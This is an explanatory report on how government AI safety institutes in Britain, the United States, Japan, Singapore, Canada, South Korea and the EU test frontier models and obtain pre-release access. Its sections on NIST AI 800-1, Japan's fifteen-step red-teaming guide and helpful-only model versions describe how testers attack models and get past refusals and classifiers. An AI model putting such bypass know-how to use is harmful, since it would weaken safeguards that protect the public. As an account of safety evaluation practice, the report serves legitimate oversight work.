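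Raimondo announced more than 200 members in February 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, along with universities, civil society groups, and businesses that use AI without developing frontier models. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives a later total of over 280. Members signed cooperative research agreements with NIST, a standard federal contract that lets an agency and an outside organisation share staff, equipment and results.

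The consortium first worked in five groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red teaming, and safety and security. It was meant to pool methods and tell NIST whether proposed practices would work in real companies. The institute needed separate agreements to test members' unreleased models, and signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

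The British institute also relied on partners, about 20 organisations that mostly had a specific task, such as building a cyber test or preparing a demonstration for ministers. The American consortium was more like a standing consultation. That suited an agency whose guidance depends on wide acceptance, though it is hard to identify a test or finding from 2024 that depended on the consortium. It continued after the institute was renamed. In 2026 its task group on monitoring and containing AI agents commented on new federal guidance on incidents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports.

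### How the security agencies came in

NIST had a more basic problem with tests for weapons. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear device, a tester needs classified knowledge of such devices. The Department of Energy's laboratories have this knowledge, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has comparable knowledge of cyber-attack, but NIST had little of either.

On 24 October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that divided the testing of AI models among agencies. The institute became the government's main point of contact for private developers who volunteered their models for testing before or after release. It was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, and to issue guidance for developers on testing for and managing risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness". The memorandum left classified testing of nuclear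 and radiological risks to the Department of Energy, and of cyber risks to the NSA.

This gave companies one office to deal with instead of several. The office was in an agency with no power to punish them, which probably made it easier for them to volunteer their models. A year earlier, the institute had been one department's response to a list of tasks, and now the President had given it a named role in national security. Because the role came from a memorandum, though, a later president could end it as easily as the institute itself.

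The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the institute, followed on 20 November. It brought together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) adds that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took part. Ten national laboratories had joined by late December, according to PNNL (2024), which was one of them.

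According to MeriTalk, the members were to coordinate research and tests on nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The British founding paper did not include conventional military uses in its list of early tests. NIST (2024) expected more agencies to join.

TRAINS was a sensible way to provide what NIST lacked. The institute could bring a model and a relationship with its developer, while the national laboratories could supply questions that no university or company was allowed to write. Britain had arranged something similar from the start by putting the head of GCHQ on its own taskforce's advisory board. The American version came a year after the institute was announced and two months before a change of president, so the institute had little time to use it under the administration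 that created it.

### The guidance on misuse: NIST AI 800-1

The institute's main publication of 2024 was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a draft of voluntary guidelines for companies. The first draft appeared on 26 July, the 270-day deadline set by the executive order. It covers deliberate misuse, including weapons, cyber-attacks and sexual images of children or non-consenting adults, but not accidents.

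Both drafts have seven objectives, each with practices, recommendations and examples of the records a company could keep. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is more developed. It is easiest to understand through the example of a developer planning a model that may be good at hacking.

Before training, the developer identifies the risk by looking at similar models already in use and forecasting what the new model will be able to do. It then writes threat profiles, each naming a possible attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks where the model could help, and the harm that would result. A criminal gang and a foreign state may need separate profiles because they might use the same ability, such as finding software flaws, in quite different ways. For each profile the developer estimates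 how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

This estimate should cover only marginal risk, which is the danger the model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. The model adds little if a hacker can get the same help from a free program, but it may add a great deal if it lets a hundred people do what previously took an expert.

The developer next plans which safeguards each expected ability would require and how much time and money they will take. The developer also protects the model from theft. One of the guide's strictest recommendations is that, if safety depends on keeping a model secret, the company should develop it only once the risk of unauthorised access is low enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

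Measurement has two parts. First, the developer tests what the model can do during and after training, using automated tests that need few resources to rule out dangerous abilities and more resource-intensive tests where the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should try to get the model's best performance, because an attacker would. Red teams then try to defeat the safeguards. They should be independent of the developer, have a clear goal and a reason to succeed, and know at least as much about the system as an attacker could. If a real attacker would have more time or skill than the red team, the developer should compensate by making the team's task easier, for example by giving it more access.

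Before release, the developer weighs the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If it cannot manage that risk adequately, it should consider changing or delaying the release. It should also consider leaving a margin of safety, since attackers will keep learning after the model is out. Once the model is in use, the developer monitors for misuse, prepares to respond to it, offers rewards for reporting flaws and promises not to sue researchers who look for them in good faith. The final objective is disclosure, mainly through regular public reports on the risks, test results and safeguards.

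The institute openly acknowledged that the science behind this work was weak. In the second draft, it warned that test results may not carry over to the real world, that developers may lack the secret or specialist knowledge to assess some risks, and that safeguards are often brittle. For example, a model that has learned to refuse a harmful request may comply when someone rewords it.

**What the comments changed.** More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), published with the second draft on 15 January 2025, lists the main additions. A comparison of the two drafts shows some changes it does not list.

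| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Threat profiles | Forecast of the model's abilities, based on similar models in use |
| Acceptable risk | A threshold for each threat profile | Safeguards matched to each expected ability |
| Security | "Model theft" | Unauthorised access, to be prevented "if necessary" |
| Organisations other than the developer | Not the focus | Advice for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
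| Bias and hallucination | Named as important but out of scope | Not named |
| Specialist appendices | None | Measurement, chemical and biological misuse, cyber misuse |

NIST also adapted the text for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers cannot monitor every user or withdraw a model after release, so some of the advice could not apply to them in the same way. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, wrote that NIST had adopted many of the group's recommendations.

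The change to thresholds probably mattered most. In the first draft, the institute asked each company to decide in advance what level of risk it would not accept and to record that level. If companies had published those records, outsiders could have compared them with later test results. The second draft refers more loosely to an organisation's "risk tolerances" and lets it choose measures it considers proportionate. Companies could follow this version more easily, but it was harder to check whether they had. There was a reasonable case for the change, because nobody could measure misuse risk precisely enough to say when a model had exceeded a company's limit.

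SIIA, the trade association for software and information companies, had pressed this point about measurement. It wanted the institute to call a practice "aspirational" where the institute could not yet give technical guidance. The second draft does not use that label, but it includes a note that companies may be unable to fully achieve some objectives with current science.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the first draft but asked for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to systems in which several AI models interact. The second draft includes practices for reporting incidents but little about such systems. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* proposed reordering the objectives to follow a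 model's life cycle, from training to the analysis of incidents. The AI Safety Institute kept its seven objectives and added a diagram showing where each fits in the cycle. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the extra detail on timing and on the supply chain.

A group that promotes open models and an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety rules both found their suggestions in the new version. Open consultation is meant to achieve this, although each group had an interest in claiming some influence.

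The guide stalled after the second round of comments closed on 15 March 2025. A year later, 20 months after the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page still listed the second public draft. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since, although the institute's successor has published other documents in the same series.

### Did the placement help?

The best argument for putting the institute in NIST is that NIST could help turn laboratory tests into common practice. Araujo and colleagues observe that standards organisations are often slow because they have to be inclusive and transparent, and that an institute with money and specialists could speed up their work and improve the result. The American institute was well placed to do this, whereas the British government left standard-setting to a separate AI Standards Hub. This advantage was of limited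 use in 2024, however, because most of the published work on evaluating frontier models came from the British side.

Neutrality was also an advantage. Companies could comment on a draft or discuss a weakness without talking to the body that might later fine them. A body without regulatory powers also attracts less political conflict, but NIST's reputation for technical neutrality gave the institute little protection, because the institute owed its existence to one president's order and its most prominent role to his memorandum.

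Araujo and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the choice. They report criticism that AI safety institutes duplicate existing standards bodies, and they argue that such institutes do best when they are small, expert and free of complicated procedures. The American institute was small, but it belonged to an agency that gets its authority from procedure, and other NIST programmes also worked on AI evaluation.

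It is unclear how much the procedure slowed the work down. NIST published drafts of three other AI documents on 29 April 2024 and final versions on 26 July, less than three months later, meeting the deadlines set by the executive order. AI 800-1 took longer, and its second draft came out five days before the presidency changed hands. The loss of political backing explains the delay at least as well as the two rounds of comments do.

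NIST staff have felt the pressure to speed up. In Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), an official named Pillitteri said the administration's emphasis on speed meant that "everything does have to move faster", and that her team was changing how it developed guidance and worked with outsiders. NIST has still continued to consult. More than 400 people joined its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That autumn, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices. An agency can evidently consult widely and still publish within months when its political leaders want the result.

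The institute's budget limited it more than hiring rules or NIST's culture did. Federal pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people AI companies also want, and the row over Christiano suggests that NIST's culture could add to the difficulty. But British officials faced a similar pay gap and still hired dozens of researchers. With $10 million, the American institute could not have built a team of that size under any hiring rules. A different parent agency would not have solved this unless Congress had also given it more money. The Department of Energy, however, already had laboratories and cleared scientists, so it could have started the classified tests without first assembling a taskforce.

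## What did Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and the European Union choose instead?

Japan, like the United States, put its institute inside an agency that already worked with industry. That agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), runs national examinations for IT specialists and advises companies on cybersecurity. American officials planned to test frontier models themselves, but Japan's institute began as a small office that coordinated ministries and laboratories and wrote guidance for business. Singapore, Canada and South Korea also relied on existing organisations, and the European Union gave the job to a regulator.

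### Japan: a small office among twelve ministries

Japan already had a leading role in AI diplomacy. As chair of the G7, it started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, a series of talks on common rules for generative AI, and by December the members had agreed on a policy framework. That same month, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told officials to set up an institute, according to the Cabinet Office's (2026) proposals for strengthening it, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*.

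The institute works through several layers of government, as *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes. A liaison conference of 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations, run by the Cabinet Office, decides policy on AI safety. A steering committee, chaired by the institute's director, discusses the institute's plans with ministry officials and partner bodies. The secretariat, in the IPA, does the daily work. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee the IPA. The wider group of ministries and agencies includes the police, the defence ministry and the ministries for health and agriculture.

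The five organisations are the IPA and four research bodies specialising in communications, natural science, informatics and industrial technology. They signed a partnership agreement with the institute in August 2024, promising joint research and advice. Japan therefore had public scientists who could study AI safety, but they worked for other organisations with their own programmes.

The director of Japan's institute, Akiko Murakami, joined IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo in 1999 and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. She remains at the Sompo group as its chief data officer while she runs the institute. Ian Hogarth also came to the British taskforce from business, but he had invested in a company whose models he would test. Murakami's job at an insurer that uses AI poses less of a conflict, although holding two jobs leaves her less time for each.

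In April 2026 the Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at the Japanese institute, including people who also worked for the IPA or one of the laboratories. A supplementary budget for the 2024 financial year gave the institute ¥380 million. That was about a quarter of the American institute's $10 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used, but the Japanese institute could also use its partners' staff and research.

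This structure gave the institute contacts across government but made it slow. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself "a virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information. It says that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly, and that limits on civil servants' pay make hiring difficult.

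Araujo and colleagues listed evaluations and standards development as the Japanese institute's activities in 2024. But the Cabinet Office wrote in 2026 that the institute lacked the people and money to do its own research and development on evaluation, and its main products in its first year were documents.

### What the evaluation guide tells a company to do

Japan's institute published two guides in September 2024, one on evaluating AI systems and one on red teaming. Both are voluntary and build on the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries had issued that spring. The guides are for companies that develop or provide systems based on large language models, the type of model behind chatbots. This is a much larger group than the frontier model developers for whom NIST mainly wrote its guidance on misuse.

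The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) defines AI safety through six elements: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It turns these into ten "perspectives", each with sample questions for evaluators. The table gives one simplified example for each.

| Perspective | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Toxic output | Does the system refuse to give information useful for cyber-attack, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction? |
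| Misinformation and manipulation | Do its answers agree with the documents it searched? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Does an answer stay the same when only a person's irrelevant attributes change? |
| High-risk and unintended use | Does the system avoid harmful output when someone uses it for a purpose its developer did not plan? |
| Privacy | Can an outsider recover personal information from the training data? |
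| Security | Can a user get round the defences and operate connected systems? |
| Explainability | Can the user see the source or reasoning behind an answer? |
| Robustness | Do repeated or reworded questions get consistent answers? |
| Data quality | Is the data accurate, and does the company know where it came from? |
| Verifiability | Do logs and technical records show how the company built the system and how it ran? |

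Suppose a bank wants a chatbot that looks up internal documents before answering customers. The bank first decides who will evaluate it. The institute expects the managers in charge of development to do most of the evaluation, but also recommends involving experts from inside or outside the bank who did not help build the system.

The evaluators start with the data, because errors or private details in it can reappear in the chatbot's answers. Next they test the language model alone. Once developers have connected the model to the bank's documents and software, the evaluators test the whole system, since a harmless model may still reveal a confidential file if the access rights are set wrongly. They repeat the tests while customers are using the system.

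At each stage the evaluators can combine automated tools, red teaming, benchmarks and checks of logs and settings. They also review the company itself, including its policies, staff training and records.

The guide works well as a checklist but gives little guidance on how good a result has to be. Several questions ask only whether there are "any problems" with a score, leaving each company to decide what counts as a problem. Weapons and cyber-attacks come up mainly under toxic output, where the evaluator checks whether the system refuses. A test for a dangerous ability would also need to measure what the model could do if an attacker got past its refusals. The institute focused on direct effects on users and left wider effects on society for later, because experts had not yet agreed on how to evaluate those wider effects.

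In March 2025, the institute added examples to the guide for systems that handle images and sound as well as text. The July 2026 version covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's page for *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024).

### Fifteen steps for red teaming

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) resembles a manual and divides red teaming into 15 steps. A bank launching a chatbot, for example, would ideally complete them before release and repeat them when the system or the threats change.

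The bank begins with planning and preparation, in steps 1 to 5:

1. Managers propose a red team, setting out its purpose, cost and schedule, and senior management decides. The team needs someone to plan and carry out attacks and someone who knows AI systems.
2. The bank finds the money, people and tools. If it hires outsiders, its contract with them should cover confidentiality, security and liability, and forbid subcontracting.
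3. The team studies the system and writes a plan. It finds out where the model came from, which documents and programs it can reach, what happens to its output and which defences are already in place.
4. The team prepares a test environment.
5. Everyone agrees on whom to alert if something goes wrong.

Most of the choices come in the third step. In a black-box test the attackers know nothing about the inside of the system, like real outsiders, while in a white-box test they know its design and can aim at particular weaknesses. A company that rents its model from someone else can usually run only black-box tests on it, but may know everything about the surrounding software, so the institute suggests combining the methods.

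The team must also choose whether to attack the live system or a copy. Testing the live system is more realistic but may disrupt the service, and hostile prompts could damage a chatbot that learns from its users. Testing a copy is safer, but the copy may behave differently. Finally, the team decides whether it is enough to show that an attack could work or whether it has to carry the attack out.

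In steps 6 to 10, the team plans and carries out the attacks. It first develops risk scenarios, such as a customer obtaining another customer's data, by asking what it needs to protect and which of the ten perspectives apply. It then turns each risk into an attack scenario with an entry point and a method. The attackers try individual prompts first and use what they learn to attack the whole system, by hand or with automated tools. They keep records throughout, and step 10 covers the remaining work after the attacks.

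In the last five steps, the team analyses its findings, checks a draft report with the people affected, and delivers a final version; managers plan and carry out improvements; and the team follows up, testing again where necessary.

Many companies could use this guide without frontier expertise, and the institute improved it by trying it out. It red-teamed a system that, much like the bank's, searches documents before it answers, and published the detailed procedure and resulting reports in March 2025, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's page for *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024). The exercise gave companies an example to copy, but it was a demonstration on a prototype and did not show what a leading developer's newest model could do.

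### Japan's institute in 2026

The institute continued to work closely with ordinary businesses. In September 2025 it released an open-source tool for running evaluations based on its guides, then met about ten companies to discuss improvements. More than 30 organisations joined its working groups on robotics, health care, data quality and the certification of AI systems. It also helped draft international standards and published guidebooks on data quality, incident response and the role of a chief AI officer.

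Promoting the use of AI is part of the Japanese institute's purpose. In *JAI-Trust*, a presentation in May, Murakami (2026) gave the aim as making Japan the world's easiest country for developing and using AI. British ministers, by contrast, had moved work on adoption out of their taskforce when it became an institute. Japan treats safety as a way to make companies and the public confident enough to adopt AI, so it has less reason to separate work on safety from work on adoption.

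In April 2026, the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute could not build evaluation tools or evaluate models by itself, and that it had not become a command centre for the national laboratories. The National Institute of Informatics had prepared a set of Japanese-language test data that the institute shared with other countries under its own name. Contractors including the technology company NEC had developed the evaluation tool. Nobody at the institute was checking models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had produced only guides for companies.

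The Cabinet Office was arguing for expansion, so it had reason to stress what was missing. Its assessment is still worth taking seriously, because the institute's list of publications largely supports it and officials rarely describe their own government's institute this way.

Japan's institute had begun to receive money and political support a few months earlier. In December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed using the British institute as the benchmark. The committee wanted every ministry to second staff to Japan's institute, and asked that the institute be allowed to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. It also hoped that developers worldwide would ask the institute to evaluate their frontier models before release. On the same day Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, roughly the size of the British institute.

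A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, about 23 times the earlier sum. The money was for evaluation methods, computing power, a test environment and research on the safety of robots that work with people. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for the institute from the economy ministry (METI), gave the same reason as the Cabinet Office, that the institute's staff and budget were inadequate for the job.

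Staffing has grown more slowly than funding. In March 2026 the institute had about 30 people. In its roadmap, the Cabinet Office expects 60 within the 2026 financial year and 100 by the 2028 financial year, half of Takaichi's target. The institute plans to test how easily people could misuse frontier models, including for chemical and biological weapons, and later to evaluate agents and robots.

By July the institute had reorganised its six teams into three groups, for strategy, evaluation research and safety verification. The new structure suggests a stronger technical role, but Japan does not intend to copy Britain completely. Under the Cabinet Office's plan, companies and laboratories would still help create the benchmarks, and the institute would gain enough skill to evaluate models and give technical advice on voluntary rules or laws.

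### Singapore, Canada and South Korea

**Singapore** made its Digital Trust Centre the country's AI safety institute in May 2024. Nanyang Technological University hosts the centre, which started in 2022 with a S$50 million grant. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, lists the centre's areas of work as testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, and ways to show where AI content came from.

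The centre also belongs to a wider group of public bodies that had worked on AI governance for years. In October 2023, a month before the Bletchley summit, Singapore's media and communications authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, which develops testing tools, published a draft catalogue of evaluations for language models. Japan used the catalogue as a source for its own evaluation guide.

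CFG noted that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, which suggests that an existing centre can start quickly. CFG could not find out how much of the 2022 grant was left for the new role.

**Canada** created a new government office but left much of the research to institutions outside it. The institute opened in November 2024 within the federal department for innovation and industry. The research organisation CIFAR runs projects proposed by scientists, and the National Research Council, a federal laboratory, carries out work that the government requests. This suited Canada, which has strong university groups in AI, because the government could fund researchers in their existing jobs instead of persuading them to become officials.

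The Canadian institute's budget of C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, less than the American institute received for its first year. But it let researchers plan further ahead than the yearly American budget did. Canada has also pooled money with others, joining the British institute in July 2025 to announce a research fund called the Alignment Project.

**South Korea** placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory, in November 2024. ETRI already employed engineers and managed technical projects, while Japan's IPA secretariat had to rely mostly on partners for both. Kim Myung-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University, became the South Korean institute's first director. The institute had separate teams for policy, evaluation and research.

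ETRI also develops AI and other technology for Korean industry, so the institute has to show that it can judge such systems independently. Because it opened late in the year, there is little early work to compare with the guides from Tokyo. Two months before the institute opened, CFG had left South Korea and Canada out of its detailed comparison because neither had announced enough about its plans.

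Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore, South Korea and Canada together, and sees their strength as giving practical guidance and making use of the research community. This description fits their reliance on existing institutions but leaves out how differently they assigned the work. Singapore and South Korea each gave one host organisation the main role, while Canada divided research between bodies that answer to different people.

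### The European Union's AI Office

The European AI Office is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its safety unit resembles an institute, and the Office represents the EU at the institutes' meetings. But according to CFG, the Commission designed the Office chiefly to apply the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and gave it an institute's tasks only when governments agreed in May 2024 to form the international network. Its initial funding of €46.5 million came from existing budgets.

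The EU AI Office differs from every other body here in its legal powers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give some of it to companies that build on their models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

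These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce them by a year. veda.ng, a personal website, reports that the powers took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Commission, working through the AI Office, can now:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code;
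- require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can evaluate a model when it cannot tell from documents whether the developer is following the law, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. These purposes are narrower than the British institute's open-ended research, but the developer cannot simply refuse an evaluation.

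Much less is publicly known about whether the Office has enough people to use these powers. In May 2024, the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technology specialists. In March 2026, Japan's institute put the Office's staff at about 60, without explaining whom it had counted. Neither figure shows how many people can test a frontier model.

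The Office was slow to fill its senior posts at first. CFG found that it still had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. The US institute had hired Paul Christiano 74 days after announcing its leadership. CFG concluded that the Office was not really a safety institute and that a new scientific body might do the technical work better.

That conclusion came nearly two years before the enforcement powers began, and a few months of slow hiring are not enough to show whether it was right. CFG's other concern, which is harder to resolve by hiring, is that the Office needs developers to explain weaknesses in their models but may issue an order or a fine based on what they say.

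### What each choice gives up

**Building research in-house** lets a government judge AI models for itself. Britain had gone furthest by 2025, when its institute employed more than 200 people, about 90 of them specialists, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. This approach stays expensive because the government has to keep competing for scarce researchers and buying computing power. A country that cannot do this may end up with an institute that is called a research body but does little research.

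**Coordinating others** costs much less. Japan produced two usable guides within eight months of opening its institute, which could reach hospitals, factories and public services through its many ministries. But Japan gave up speed and the ability to check claims for itself. If a developer had told the Japanese government in 2025 that a new model could not help to make a weapon, the institute would have needed a partner to check. The guides were valuable to companies, but the institute's weakness was that it had little else.

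**Reusing an existing body** saves the months that a new organisation spends on buildings, contracts and hiring. Singapore's early red teaming is the best example. But the government gives up some control over what the researchers study, since a university or laboratory has other funders and older priorities. Canada's arrangement lets it support several groups at once, though no single team may build up the experience of testing one frontier model after another.

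Because the EU combines testing with enforcement, its evaluators' findings can have legal consequences. Their evidence therefore has to be strong enough to survive a challenge in court, and the EU loses some of the informality that made developers willing to talk to the British and American institutes. The evaluators also share an office with the people who apply a long and complicated law, so urgent legal work can take staff and attention away from research.

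A government can combine these choices, as Japan is now trying to do, but most of them still require in-house technical staff. The AI Office needs experts to judge whether a developer's evaluation is adequate, and a coordinating body needs them to tell good outside research from bad. The clearest evidence comes from Japan, which tried for two years to manage with very few technical staff and then set out to hire many more.

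## How did institutes without legal powers get access to unreleased models?

The British and American institutes could only ask developers for access, so which models they saw, in what form and how long before release depended on what each company would agree to. The European Commission, by contrast, has been able since August 2026 to order a developer to let its experts test a model.

### What access can mean

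Anyone can use a released model through a website or an API, which lets other software send questions to the model. An institute that gets API access a few weeks before release can run many of its tests. To learn more, it needs things that ordinary customers never receive.

| What the developer provides | What a tester can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product responds to ordinary users and to attackers | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
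| A version with safeguards removed | What the model can do for someone who has got past its refusals | How hard it is to get past them |
| Early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training | How fast an ability is growing, in time to prepare better tests | How capable the finished model will be |
| Details of the safeguards | Which layer of defence failed, and why | Whether attackers without those details would succeed |
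| Internal documents | What the developer has already tested, and how it trained the model | Whether the developer's own results are right |

Versions without safeguards are especially useful for studying dangerous abilities. If the public version of a model refuses to plan a cyber-attack, a tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or has only been trained to refuse. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing, so the tester can see what the model can do. The tester still needs the finished version to measure how much effort it would take an attacker to get the same help.

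By 2025 companies were giving the institutes this kind of access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave the British institute helpful-only versions for its tests of the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic let British and American testers attack several successive versions of its classifiers, the separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The testers could therefore find faults and check whether later versions fixed them.

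Companies still withheld a lot of information. In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that the British researchers received none about how companies train their leading models. Without those details, testers cannot easily rule out that a model did well because the test questions were in its training data.

Time matters as much as the kind of access. Some outside reviewers have had more than 20 working days before a release, others less than a week, and some no time at all. A few days are enough to run automated sets of questions, but not an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Late results also leave the developer fewer options, because the night before a launch it may still be able to adjust a filter but cannot retrain the model.

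The developer may also change the model during the tests. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) treats changing model versions as a separate access problem, because researchers cannot repeat a test on a version that the developer has replaced. The problem is greater before release, because the institute may be testing a version that the public never gets.

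Developers have a legitimate reason to limit deep access, because each additional person who has it increases the risk that someone will steal the model or learn how to defeat its defences. An institute therefore has to show that it can keep secrets before it can expect much access.

### What the companies promised, and the dispute of April 2024

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to early access at their meeting with Rishi Sunak in May 2023. At Bletchley that November, ten companies endorsed testing before and after release. Sunak presented this as a settled arrangement, but in the published text the companies accepted only the principle of testing and a role for governments in it. None committed to giving the British institute a particular model by a particular date.

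In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was not working. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter's summary of the report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the British institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had recently released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

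The AI Safety Institute had given a different impression. Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) reported in February that the institute claimed to have started pre-deployment testing. In May the institute repeated that it had tested a frontier model before the developer deployed it, and added that the Chancellor had announced this in the Budget. It did not name the model or the company.

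These accounts are compatible, because the institute's wording would have been accurate even if one developer had cooperated and three others had not. But that wording did not show that access was routine. It is harder to say whether the three companies had broken a promise, because the public text was vague and nobody had published what their chief executives agreed to in Downing Street.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took the reports seriously enough to ask the next government, in its May 2024 report on AI governance, to name any developer that had refused access and give the reasons for refusing. This would only have caused a company some embarrassment, but it would have let outsiders see whether the voluntary system worked.

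The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, went further in *Safety first?*, published the same year. Its researchers spoke to dozens of specialists in AI evaluation and in the safety systems of other industries, including pharmaceuticals. They concluded that evaluations were of some use for exploring what models can do but could not establish that the models, or products built on them, were safe. They favoured legal powers to compel access. Their argument also implied that access to a model would never be enough by itself to establish safety, because the same model may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

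Companies made a second set of promises at the Seoul summit that May, when sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before release and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. The text was again loose on government testing. Companies would take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They would also explain whether and how governments took part in their assessments, a promise a company could keep by saying that governments had no part.

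In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and announced that the British institute had tested it beforehand. This is the first known case in which a developer named a model that an institute had tested before release. The British institute had also shared its results with the American one under an agreement between the two governments. Politico's report had appeared only two months earlier, so Anthropic had either changed its practice quickly or been closer to an agreement than the report suggested.

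### The American agreements of August 2024

The American institute took a more formal route. On 29 August 2024, a date recorded by the EA Crux Project, a secondary source, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST published a summary of the terms:

- The institute would receive access to major new models from each company before and after their public release.
- The institute and the companies would do joint research on evaluating abilities and risks, and on ways to reduce those risks.
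- The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

These agreements were more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley or Seoul. Each company had signed a document with a named government body, and the access covered future models as well as current ones. The commitment to continue access after release was also useful, because users often find new ways to draw abilities out of a model months after launch.

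NIST did not announce a minimum testing period, a list of the versions that companies would supply, or a definition of a "major" new model, although these details determine how useful a test is. It also described no penalty for failing to cooperate, and had no power to impose one. The agreements gave the institute a regular channel to two companies, but how well this worked still depended on the companies wanting to use it.

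### The argument over voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access usually argue first that it is faster. A ministry can agree terms with a company in weeks, while a law takes years and may be out of date when it comes into force. The Labour Party promised in opposition to replace the voluntary deal with a legal duty to share test results, as Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported. After more than two years in office it had not done so, and the institute would have tested nothing in that time if it had waited for a law.

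They also argue that trust produces better access than compulsion. A law has to define what companies must hand over, and a reluctant company can supply only that. In 2023 few legislators could have written a sensible clause on helpful-only models or early versions of classifiers. Companies later offered both because they found the testing useful. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, a 2026 think-tank article, credits the institute with finding more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5's protections against biological misuse, all of which OpenAI fixed before release. Engineers who expected a fine for each weakness might have been less open about where to look.

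Critics reply that a company that gives access voluntarily can also choose the model, the version and the timetable, and can stop whenever it likes. It has most reason to stop when it is in a hurry or expects a bad result, which is when an outside test would be most valuable. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill also has reason not to publish anything that might offend them.

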